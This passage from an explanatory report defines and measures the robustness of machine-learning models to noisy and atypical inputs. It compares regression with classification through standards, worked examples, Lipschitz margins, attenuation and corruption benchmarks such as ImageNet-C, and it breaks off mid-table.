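# Robustness of machine-learning models to noisy and atypical inputs, in regression and classification

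## What does it mean for a model to be robust to noisy or atypical inputs?

A model is robust when it performs about as well on noisy or unusual inputs as on the inputs it was built for. Noise can come from a low-quality camera, a bad telephone line or typing mistakes. Unusual inputs are rare but may contain no noise. Models often score well in the laboratory but then encounter both kinds of input in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a 2020 field study in Thailand of a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The model had matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in the clinics it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

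### Learning from examples

A phone app might use a photograph of a plate of food to name the dish or estimate its calories. Naming the dish is classification, which means choosing from a fixed list, and estimating the calories is regression, which means predicting a quantity. Each task uses a model, a function f that turns an input x (the photograph, stored as a long list of pixel brightnesses) into an output f(x). Developers collect photographs with the correct answers attached, called labels, and a program adjusts the numbers inside f until the outputs fit the labels, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

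To judge the fit, developers choose a loss function ℓ, which assigns a penalty to each output. For calories it is often the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is the label, so that a miss by 100 calories costs four times as much as a miss by 50. For dish names the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, although training usually needs a smoother stand-in. Training is then a search for the version of f with a small average loss over the n training examples:

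(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low average error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a flexible model can memorise its examples, including their accidental details (overfitting). Developers therefore keep some labelled photographs, the test data, out of training and score the finished model on them.

The test error is a fair estimate of the error in use only if the training photographs, the test photographs and the users' photographs are all independent draws from the same data distribution. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. The distribution determines how often each kind of photograph and answer occurs. Here, pizza is common, tripe is rare, and most photographs are taken by lamplight. A model that performs well under this assumption generalises in the ordinary sense, and robustness concerns how it performs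 when conditions change.

Noise can affect an example's input or its label. Input noise is random error in what the model is given. In a dim restaurant, the camera sensor adds speckle, and the model receives x + ε instead of the clean image x, where ε is a list of random numbers. In the standard mathematical treatment, each number comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Label noise is error in the answers, such as when somebody tags a moussaka as lasagne or types 250 calories for 520. It gives the model wrong answers to learn from during training, and in test data it makes the score inaccurate. A photograph that a user takes has no label, so label noise does not arise there.

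Researchers study input noise under controlled conditions by applying corruptions, which are defined ways of degrading an input, such as blur or Gaussian noise. They choose the severity of each corruption, so two laboratories can degrade the same photographs in the same way. In noise training, the main remedy for fragile models, developers add noise to the training inputs while keeping the correct answers.

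### "Under any circumstances"

In their technical report TR 24029-1, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2021) define robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note to the definition, these circumstances can include hardware failure as well as changes in the data.

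No useful model meets this definition if it is taken literally. For example, a photograph taken with a thumb over the lens holds no information about the dish. Freiesleben and Grote also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results on the limits of learning, as showing that for any given model there is some deployment distribution on which its performance drops. The definition also doesn't specify how far performance can fall before a model has failed to "maintain" it, so it is unclear whether a drop from 90% of dishes right to 89.9% counts as a failure. The assessment procedure that ISO/IEC set out in the same report therefore begins by stating the robustness goals and the metrics for judging whether the system meets them.

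In the survey chapter *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) start from a loose definition, in which a robust model sustains stable performance when its input data change. They object that a tester cannot apply this definition because it does not specify the range of changes and "stable" is vague. In their refined version, a deployed model is robust if input variations within a specified domain of potential changes do not degrade its predictive performance below a permitted level. Since nobody can list in advance every change a deployed model will encounter, they suggest that artificial distortions can serve as a proxy for the unforeseen ones and at least allow models to be compared. How well these distortions represent real changes is an empirical question.

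The refined definition rests on the account of Freiesleben and Grote, two philosophers of science, who break robustness into four parts. There is a target, the thing that should hold steady, and a modifier, the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

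d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between the target's original state and its state after the change. The expression do(M = m), borrowed from the study of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to m, or could, rather than waiting for that value to occur.

Suppose the target is the share of dishes the app names correctly, the modifier is the noise level σ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the tolerance is three percentage points. The app names 90% of dishes correctly without added noise, 88% at σ = 0.05 and 84% at σ = 0.1. It is not robust over the domain from 0 to 0.1, because accuracy drops by six points, but it is robust over the domain from 0 to 0.05 if accuracy falls steadily with noise. A claim that a model is robust therefore needs to state both the domain and the tolerance.

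Because the condition must hold for every m, a single bad scenario inside the domain breaks robustness, however unlikely it is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from uncertainty estimation, which gives likelier scenarios more weight. But the accuracy at each noise level is an average over photographs and random draws of the noise, so a model can meet this condition while failing badly on a few photographs. The formula also limits changes in accuracy in both directions, so an app whose accuracy rose by five points under noise would violate it. Ben Braiek and Khomh's version restricts only degradation, which is closer to what engineers want.

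The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that both the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it remain underspecified, which leaves companies with little guidance on how to show compliance. The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. One standard devoted to robustness is at an early stage. The German standards institute, DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the date work began in its project entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework*.

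### Inside and outside the intended domain

Deciding which changes a model should be robust to usually starts with the set of inputs it is meant to handle. ISO/IEC (2023) define a domain as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment, and they call robustness inseparable from it. In their example of a system that captures faces, the faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. A developer who has written down such limits can systematically vary the inputs within them and can also tell when an input falls outside them.

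The third part of the series, on statistical testing, gives the boundary a larger role. It is a draft dated 8 December 2025, and its final wording may differ. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC project, and the ISO/IEC catalogue entry from that stage lists the document as under development. The draft divides robustness into in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness, and illustrates both with a speech-recognition system designed for German as spoken in Germany (ISO/IEC, 2025).

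In-domain robustness covers special conditions that arise within the intended use. For a speech recognition system, these include distant background voices, a poor microphone, a damaged audio file and rare words. For example, German has absorbed many technical terms from English, and even a noise-free recording of one may be hard for the system because the word looks unlike most German words. Such a word is an atypical input that still falls within the intended use.

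Austrian German is outside this system's intended domain because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. Testing the system on Austrian speakers helps a buyer in Vienna know what to expect, but it is not a guarantee that the system works for those speakers.

The draft's remaining example is subtler because it involves no new kind of recording. The system is intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in use 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose it recognises 95% of men's words and 85% of women's, and everyone speaks equally much. Overall, it would recognise 90% of words with an even split, 93% with the 80/20 split, and 87% if the proportions were reversed, even though it treats each recording exactly the same way. Robustness therefore also concerns shifts in the mix of cases, which cleaner microphones would not correct.

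The draft mainly distinguishes inputs inside the intended domain from inputs outside it, whereas machine-learning researchers usually call an input "out-of-distribution" when it differs from the training data. Ben Braiek and Khomh, for instance, call data in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training set or one close to it. If the developers of the German system trained it only on studio recordings, a noisy telephone call would be in-domain under the draft but out-of-distribution relative to the training data. Much of the case for noise training rests on this mismatch, because adding noise to the training inputs brings them closer to the conditions the system was meant to handle.

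The ISO definitions also concern whole systems, of which a model is one part. A robust system can contain a fragile model if the system detects bad inputs and hands control to a human operator. The ISO/IEC draft explicitly allows for this.

### Staying right and staying the same

"Robust to noise" has two meanings that people often run together. A model may keep giving the right answer when noise enters, or it may keep giving the same answer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, observes that confusion between such definitions has produced claims that seem to contradict each other and do not. For a classifier, write c(x) for the true class of an input and x̃ for its noisy version. Three probabilities, taken over the inputs and the noise, then separate the ideas:

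- Clean accuracy: A = P( f(x) = c(x) )
- Accuracy under noise: R = P( f(x̃) = c(x) )
- Stability: S = P( f(x̃) = f(x) )

Liu has longer names for the last two, "corrupted-instance robustness accuracy" and "prediction-change robustness". In the terms of Freiesleben and Grote, the target has changed: for R it is the model's performance, for S its predictions. (When the output is a number, exact sameness is usually too strict, and a tolerated difference takes its place.)

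Suppose the food app names 90 of 100 clean photographs correctly. Noise changes eight of its answers: six go from right to wrong, one from wrong to right, and one from a wrong dish to another wrong dish. Stability is 0.92. Accuracy under noise is 0.85, since 90 − 6 + 1 = 85. The performance drop, A − R, is five points.

An app that outputs "pizza" for every photograph has a stability of 1 at any noise level. If the test contains ten dishes in equal numbers, its accuracy is 0.1 with or without noise, so its performance drop is zero. The app maintains its level of performance under any amount of noise, but it is useless. A small drop can therefore be interpreted only alongside accuracy on clean inputs. For this reason, Ben Braiek and Khomh, like Freiesleben and Grote, treat good ordinary generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

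Stability still limits how much noise can change accuracy. Correctness can differ between x and x̃ only where the answer has changed, so A and R differ by at most 1 − S. In the example the limit is eight points and the actual drop was five. High stability and high clean accuracy together therefore guarantee high accuracy under noise. Liu gives an exact formula for unbiased classifiers, equivalent to R = A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S). This is correct for two classes if noise changes right and wrong answers at the same rate. Liu states it for any number of classes, but it fails with ten dishes, for example, because a wrong answer that changes will mostly change to another wrong answer. With any number of classes, a model with perfect clean accuracy and a stability of 0.6 gets 60% right under noise, and more training on clean photographs can't raise its clean accuracy any further.

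Stability is also easier to measure, because the tester needs no correct answers, only the model's outputs before and after the change. *Robustness guideline* (2025), from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives a worked example of a system that sorts complaints into true and false ones. The tester takes equal numbers of each, changes 5% of the words at random using a stock of Spanish vocabulary, and examines how much the outputs vary. The agency is most concerned about true complaints being classed as false. A test of variation alone would miss a system that made this error consistently, so the tester also needs the correct labels.

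Another difficulty with random word changes is that some alter the meaning of the text. Deleting "not" from a complaint, for example, may change its correct class. Liu calls a change relevant if it alters the true class and irrelevant if it does not. After a relevant change, the appropriate measure would be P( f(x̃) = c(x̃) ), the probability that the prediction matches the new true class, because R counts the outdated answer as correct. Testers mostly use R anyway, because they know the label of the original but rarely that of the altered version. They therefore assume that the noise is mild enough to leave the true class unchanged. Noise training relies on the same assumption when it keeps the old label on the noisy input.

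### Random noise and worst-case changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, whereas a sensor's errors are not chosen for that purpose. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention medical images to which an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice, causing the model to label harmless moles as malignant tumours. Robustness against such attacks has a large literature of its own. This report focuses on random noise and discusses adversarial changes where the comparison helps.

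The mathematical difference lies in what one does with the possible disturbances: average over them, or search them for the worst. For random noise, R is an average, the chance of a right answer over the draws that nature happens to make. For worst-case changes one fixes a size r and counts an input as a success only if

f(x + δ) = c(x) for every δ no longer than r.

A model is not robust at an input if even one allowed perturbation δ makes its output wrong. Liu instead defines robustness as the length of the smallest change to the input that makes the output wrong, which is a natural measure when nobody knows what an attacker will try.

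A classifier can withstand large random noise and still fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and answers according to whether the sum is above or below a threshold. If a correctly classified photograph lies at distance m from the boundary, called its margin, an attacker can flip the answer by moving the photograph straight towards the boundary by slightly more than m. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the photograph's k values has a total length of about σ√k, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ. If σ = m/2, the noise flips the answer only when that component exceeds two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has k = 150,528, and √k is about 388, so the noise is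 roughly 194 times as long as the attacker's change but still leaves the answer correct in almost 98% of draws.

Real networks have curved boundaries, and their figures differ from those in the example. But the example shows how a model can handle heavy speckle well and still fail on an invisible change, and why a good score under random noise doesn't mean the model can withstand an attacker.

Many everyday disturbances are neither random in this sense nor malicious. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a traffic-sign model that is trained where it rarely snows and then shown signs in heavy snow. Snow covers whole patches of a sign, so the errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated, and independent Gaussian noise imitates snow poorly. Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest replacing a region of the image with white pixels instead.

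## How does robustness differ between regression and classification?

When speckle noise slightly changes a photograph of food, a classifier that names the dish gives either the same name or a different one. A regression model that estimates the calories nearly always gives a slightly different number, and somebody has to decide how large a change is acceptable. The same noise can therefore leave a classifier's answers unchanged while making almost all of a regression model's predictions worse. Training on noisy inputs also affects the two kinds of model differently.

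### The paired definitions

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness for both regression and classification. Gradient boosted models add up the outputs of many small decision trees and can do either task. Let x′ be an altered version of an input x, and let ε be the maximum allowed distance ‖x − x′‖ between them. Here ε is a single number, not the random noise itself.

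- A classifier f is ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < ε.
- A regression model f is (ε, δ)-robust at x if |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < ε.

Neither definition depends on the correct answer, so both describe stability rather than accuracy. The requirement on classifiers is currently used in industry. For example, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies it to a model for a space application.

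Both definitions need a distance measure. Einziger and colleagues use the largest change in any single input value. In one of their examples, changing a photograph of an 80 km/h sign by at most 3 steps on a 256-step colour scale made a model read it as a 30 km/h sign, so the model is not ε-robust at that photograph for any ε above 3 steps. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) stress that such distance measures are "choices of the analyst and not intrinsic properties of the world" in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper on machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars.

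A developer can often estimate ε from the expected disturbances, such as the known error of a sensor. The tolerance δ depends on how people use the output. A shift of 50 calories may not matter to a diner but may matter to a dietitian adding up a patient's daily intake. Classification needs no δ, because its definition of robustness allows no change in the predicted class.

In an example from Airbus, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) drew on the judgement of structural experts to choose δ. Their paper, *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tests networks that estimate 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, in place of a slow simulation. When each load varies by up to 5%, each stress may move by up to 5% of its predicted value, or by up to 1 unit if that value is 10 or less. A percentage alone would be too strict for values near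 zero. However, the tolerance drops oddly just above 10, so a stress of 10 may move by 1 unit but a stress of 11 by only 0.55.

A test point met the requirement only if none of the 81 stresses could leave its permitted range. Of 1,000 test points, 558 met the requirement for a network trained for two epochs, and 552 for one trained for 500 epochs.

A correct network can fail this test. Suppose one load contributes +100 to a stress and another contributes −80, for a total of 20. If the first grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the true stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a rise of 45%. A perfect model would predict that rise and fail the test. In regression, any change to the input may change the true answer. The same problem arises in classification only when the change alters the true class, which is uncommon if ε is small.

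Both definitions cover every change up to the limit, including the worst one. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a model can usually meet a requirement against it only with some probability. Delseny and colleagues mention a probabilistic definition. For the model y = 2x, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 changes the output by a random amount with standard deviation 1, so the output stays within δ = 2 of its original value about 95% of the time.

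### Local and global robustness

The definitions so far are local, which means that they concern one input and its surroundings. ISO/IEC give the example of a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a car. A local property might require the same answer after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, but this guarantees nothing about the next photograph. A global property covers every possible input. Developers more often check local properties, according to ISO/IEC, because they are easier to specify. Global ones are practical where each input has a meaning of its own, as in collision avoidance for aircraft, because engineers can state which values are valid. Nobody can do this for the individual pixels of a photograph. (Delseny and colleagues use "global" differently, for combined changes in anything that affects the system, including its design settings.)

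Over a continuous range of inputs, a classifier can't be ε-robust everywhere unless it always gives the same answer. If it gives two different answers, it must switch from one to the other at some point in that range, and inputs close enough to that point are not ε-robust. The regression model y = 2x, by contrast, is (ε, 2ε)-robust at every x. A classifier can still be ε-robust at every input that occurs in practice if the gap between the classes is wide enough.

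Einziger and colleagues offer a practical compromise for both regression and classification. They call a model ρ-universally robust over a set of inputs if it is robust on at least a fraction ρ of them. The two Airbus networks reach ρ = 0.558 and ρ = 0.552 on the test points.

### Slopes and margins

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function can get. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, define it as the smallest number L for which

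‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

For a straight line it is the size of the slope, so y = 2x has L = 2.

In regression, an input change smaller than ε moves the output by at most Lε, so the model is (ε, δ)-robust everywhere if Lε ≤ δ. With L = 2 and δ = 1, for example, the model can tolerate input changes of up to 0.5. To tolerate larger changes at the same δ, the developer has to reduce L. But if the true relation has a slope of 2, a model with a smaller L gives wrong answers on clean inputs. Training slides on stability from ANITI (2024), an AI institute in Toulouse, describe this as a balance between good regression performance and stability. One method they list is to limit L by constraining the network's weights.

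For a two-class classifier, L applies to the score f(x), whose sign determines the class. It can't usefully apply to the class label itself because, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out, the label has an infinite slope at the boundary, even though it is constant away from it. Noise has to push the score to zero to change the label, so the distance from x to the boundary, called the margin, is at least |f(x)|/L. For example, a score of 3 with L = 2 guarantees a margin of at least 1.5.

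Halving all of a classifier's scores halves L but leaves the signs and the margins unchanged. Béthune and colleagues use this argument to show that restricting networks to L = 1 does not limit the classifications they can compute, although it does limit regression. They assigned random labels to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy. Memorising these labels takes a very intricate boundary. The researchers also prove that if a gap separates the classes, some network with L = 1 makes no errors. A small L is therefore evidence that a classifier is robust only if its scores are large in comparison.

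Noise that stays within a classifier's margin doesn't change its prediction, but wide margins may be hard to obtain. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there are problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary learning reaches perfect accuracy. It argues that learning the robust classifier takes more data. Béthune and colleagues find that at a given training accuracy, a developer can widen the margins only up to a point, and that widening them further requires accepting more errors.

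Reducing random noise also lowers error by different amounts in the two tasks. Halving σ cuts the mean squared error that the noise causes in a linear regression model to a quarter. For a classifier with a flat boundary and an input at margin m, halving σ from m/2 to m/4 cuts the chance of a changed answer from 2.3% to about 0.003%. Reducing σ doesn't help if the input is exactly on the boundary, because noise of any size puts it on the wrong side half the time.

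### What noise does to the best slope

A small example shows how noise changes the best model for each task. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A sensor reports x + u, where u is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. A model that multiplies the reading by b has the mean squared error

E[(2x − b(x + u))²] = (2 − b)² + 0.25b².

The term (2 − b)² is the error on clean inputs, and 0.25b² is the error added by input noise. With b = 2, the clean error is 0 and the error under noise is 1.0. The error under noise is smallest at b = 1.6, where it is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, but the clean error rises to 0.16, so no single slope is best for both conditions. A model trained on noisy readings learns a slope of 1.6, and noise training deliberately produces this effect.

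Statisticians study this situation as regression with errors in variables, and they call the flattening attenuation. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, cites work on it from as early as 1904 and gives the factor by which the slope shrinks:

1 / (1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²).

σₓ is the noise level and σ_range is the standard deviation of the true inputs. In the example, the factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which reduces the slope from 2 to 1.6. The factor does not depend on the number of training examples, so collecting more data does not restore the slope. It does not depend on label noise either, because errors in y scatter the predictions without biasing the slope.

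Ting tested whether neural networks also show the effect. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy examples of y = 2x. The predictions covered about 0.9 of the true range when the inputs varied three times as much as the noise, 0.5 when the two varied equally, and about 0.1 when the ratio was 0.3, much as the formula predicts. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation that penalises large weights, made no difference at any strength he tried. The results match the formula partly because he chose a straight line as the true relation, since curved relations have no such simple factor. The first paper in the series, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), warns that correcting the effect by calibration becomes very difficult for higher-order polynomials or several inputs.

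The lower slope can be the right choice, although Ting, an astronomer, treats attenuation as a bias that needs correcting. In the example, when the true x is 2, the correct answer is 4, but the model with slope 1.6 predicts 3.2 on average. When the *reading* is 2, the correct answers average 3.2 if x and the noise are both Gaussian, because a high reading is partly due to chance. The model is therefore biased for a given true value but unbiased for a given reading. The slope of 1.6 is better for someone who will only ever have noisy readings, but someone who wants the underlying law, or who will later have a better sensor, needs the slope of 2.

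Ting's correction, LatentNN, serves the second purpose. It treats the true inputs of the training examples as unknowns and estimates them along with the network's weights. It needs to be given the noise levels of both inputs and labels, and it works best when the input noise is less than about half the spread of the data. The example's ratio of 0.5 is at that limit.

Attenuation can be much weaker in models with many inputs. Suppose 100 sensors measure the same x with independent noise of variance 0.25 each, and the model averages their readings. The averaged noise has variance 0.0025, and the best slope is about 1.995. Noise affects a regression model's output only in directions in which that output varies, so a calorie model can average away much of the speckle in a photograph. Ting likewise finds attenuation most serious when there are few informative inputs.

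### What noise does to the best threshold

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes whose inputs are Gaussian, centred at −1 and +1, with standard deviation 0.5. By symmetry the best threshold is 0, two standard deviations from each centre, and the error is 2.3%. Adding the same noise as before, of variance 0.25, raises the total variance from 0.25 to 0.5. Each centre is then only 1.41 standard deviations from the threshold, so the error rises to 7.9%. But the noise widens both classes equally, so the best threshold is still 0 and training on noisy inputs would not change it.

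The errors increase because the two classes overlap and Gaussian noise is occasionally large. If every input were exactly −1 or +1 and the noise always stayed below 1 in size, the classifier would make no errors, whereas the regression model y = 2x would still pass on all the noise.

The unchanged threshold depends on the symmetry of the example. Suppose instead that 90% of inputs belong to the class at −1, as when most patients are healthy. The best threshold is the point where the two classes are equally likely given the reading, which is

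t = (s²/2) ln(0.9/0.1),

where s² is the total variance. Without noise t is 0.27, and with noise it is 0.55. The classifier now faces the same choice as the regression model, as the table shows.

| Task | Rule | Clean error | Error under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, y = 2x | slope 2 (best without noise) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Regression, y = 2x | slope 1.6 (best with noise) | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Two classes, 50/50 | threshold 0 (best for both) | 2.3% | 7.9% |
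| Two classes, 90/10 | threshold 0.27 (best without noise) | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Two classes, 90/10 | threshold 0.55 (best with noise) | 1.9% | 3.9% |

Under noise, raising the threshold from 0.27 to 0.55 lowers the overall error rate from 4.7% to 3.9%, but increases the share of the rare class that is missed from 15% to 26%. If the rare class is a disease, a doctor may well prefer the threshold of 0.27 despite its higher overall error rate. The threshold can also move when the classes have unequal spreads, or when the noise is stronger for one class than for the other.

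### Stability and sensitivity in the ISO/IEC standards

In the 2021 overview from the ISO/IEC 24029 series, ISO/IEC list separate performance measures for classification and for interpolation, their usual term for regression. They also name two goals for mathematical proof, "interpolation stability" and a "maximum stable space for perturbation resistance". Their proposal for the second part of the series paired the maximum stable space with "the uncertainty of an interpolator". These names suggest that the goals closely match the definitions above. Interpolation stability would be a bound on how far a regression output can move, and the maximum stable space would be the largest region around an input in which a decision holds, which is closely related to the margin.

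The second part, published in 2023, uses two properties, stability and sensitivity. ISO/IEC recommend stability, in the same sense as before, for decisions such as classification. Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. ISO/IEC consider it especially suitable for interpolation and regression, usually as a threshold on that variation, which corresponds to δ. However, they also describe a stability criterion for regression. Both properties suit tasks in which similar inputs should produce similar outputs. For chaotic systems, where tiny input changes should have large effects, ISO/IEC advise against stability except to compare networks.

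The published note to the definition of sensitivity probably contains an editing error. According to the note, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the change in the input is informative, which contradicts the definition above it. In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC explained that stability means not responding when the change is noise, and that sensitivity means responding when it is informative.

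### Borderline cases

Most classifiers contain a regression model. Einziger and colleagues describe a gradient boosted classifier as a set of regression models, one for each class, and a rule that picks the class with the highest score. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a change in the input can shrink the gap between the top two scores by at most 2L times the size of the change. The margin, which is the smallest change that can alter the predicted class, is therefore at least the gap divided by 2L.

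Many programs use these scores directly, as class probabilities. Suppose noise lowers the food app's probability for pizza from 0.95 to 0.55. The name stays the same, but a program that asks for a second photograph whenever the probability is below 0.8 will now ask for one. These programs need a tolerance δ, just as regression does. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing extends sensitivity to cover changes in a model's confidence. One of its examples adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the confidence in a positive sentiment does not fall by more than a set amount.

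Attenuation also affects probabilities, even in the symmetric example where the threshold stays at 0. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities) are 8 times the reading for clean inputs but 4 times the reading for noisy ones. For a reading of 0.5, a model fitted to clean inputs gives the class at +1 a probability of 98%, but the correct probability under noise is 88%. Training on noisy inputs would make this model's probabilities more accurate without changing its decisions.

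Ordered categories, such as five grades of disease severity, fit neither definition well. If a grading model is treated as a classifier, ε-robustness counts it as the same failure whether noise moves a patient from grade 2 to grade 3 or from grade 0 to grade 4. A developer can instead treat the grades as numbers and require (ε, δ)-robustness with δ = 1, which permits a change of one grade. Any δ below 1 makes this requirement equivalent to ε-robustness. Treating grades as numbers assumes that the steps between them are equally serious, which may be false if treatment starts at grade 3.

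Many regression models feed a decision with a fixed threshold. A blood-oxygen sensor, for example, sounds an alarm when its reading falls below a set level. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study by the European aviation safety agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, checked the stability of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. Suppose the staff replace a bearing when the estimate falls below 100 hours. An estimate of 300 hours can then be wrong by almost 200 without changing what they do, but an estimate of 105 can be wrong by only 5. The acceptable δ is the distance from the estimate to the threshold, so it varies from input to input, and the model has a margin like a classifier's.

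In this setting, the slope with the smallest squared error may produce the wrong number of alarms. Take y = 2x again, with Gaussian x and an alarm for values above 4. The true value exceeds 4 in 2.3% of cases. With slope 1.6, the alarm sounds in only 1.3%, because attenuation lowers the high predictions. With slope 2, it sounds in 3.7%, because noise pushes some cases with true values below 4 over the alarm level. If the alarm level for the model with slope 1.6 is lowered from 4 to 3.2, both models sound the alarm for the same readings, those above 2.

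## How is robustness to noise measured?

A tester usually runs a model on clean inputs, runs it again on noisy copies, and compares the two scores. The result depends on how the tester scales the noise and summarises the scores, and two reasonable summaries can rank the same two models differently.

### A performance-drop test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the food app still works in dim restaurants. Under the draft on statistical testing from ISO/IEC, the test would go roughly as follows:

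1. Name the noise. The developer chooses Gaussian noise to imitate speckle. The draft favours disturbances that can realistically occur, such as power-line interference in heart recordings.
2. Set the severities, for example σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
3. Fix the threshold, for example a drop of at most six percentage points at every severity, and justify it in writing.
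4. Score the app on clean photographs and then, with the same metric, on noisy copies.
5. Subtract, and compare each drop with the threshold.

Setting the threshold first stops the developer from choosing one that the app happens to meet. The draft also requires testing each disturbance alone, where possible, and in meaningful combinations, since a photograph can be both dark and blurred.

The test set has to be large enough to measure the drop in accuracy precisely. In the earlier example, accuracy on 100 photographs dropped by five points. The standard error of that drop is about 2.6 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, and the developer can't tell whether the app meets a six-point threshold. With 2,500 photographs, the standard error would be about half a point. Using noisy copies of the same photographs also makes the estimate more precise. If the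 developer had used 100 clean photographs and 100 different noisy ones, the standard error would have been 4.7 points.

ISO/IEC describe a second kind of test, which measures stability by counting individual failures. The tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks whether the output changes. The system passes if the share of failures stays below a threshold.

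### ImageNet-C and corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied a common set of corruptions for testing image classifiers, called ImageNet-C. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
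- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which makes 75 versions of each photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how models handle corruptions they haven't seen.

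Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. The relative corruption error compares increases in error instead:

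Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

For example, suppose a model's error rates on fog at the five severities add up to 250 points and AlexNet's add up to 400. The corruption error is 250/400, or 62.5%. If the clean error rates are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (250 − 120)/(400 − 220), or 72%.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks had improved on mCE but hardly at all on relative mCE, which had, if anything, worsened. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted inputs mainly because they made fewer errors on clean ones.

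Scores are now much better, although models with similar clean accuracy can still differ widely in robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for large pretrained image models, each with a simple classifier trained on top. The DINOv3 model scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, with a clean accuracy of 88.4%. SigLIP 2 has a slightly higher clean accuracy of 89.1% but scores 30.0.

An mCE can be interpreted only if its reference model is known. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using 49 kinds of corruption. Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9 on MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image. This figure can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7 because the reference is Gemma-3-12B. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses a different reference, VGG16-BN. On that benchmark,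 MnasNet, a small network, makes 1.85 times as many errors as the reference under corruption, even though its accuracy on clean images is above 97%.

Saxena and colleagues also found that how severe a corruption looks to a person poorly predicts how difficult it is for a model. On MMBench, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. The mildest glass blur also lowered scores more than the stronger versions did. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that passes at a high severity will also pass at lower ones.

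### When measures disagree

Suppose noise lowers model A's accuracy from 60% to 57% and model B's from 90% to 80%. The two corruption errors in the table also use a reference model, whose error rate the noise raises from 30% to 50%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
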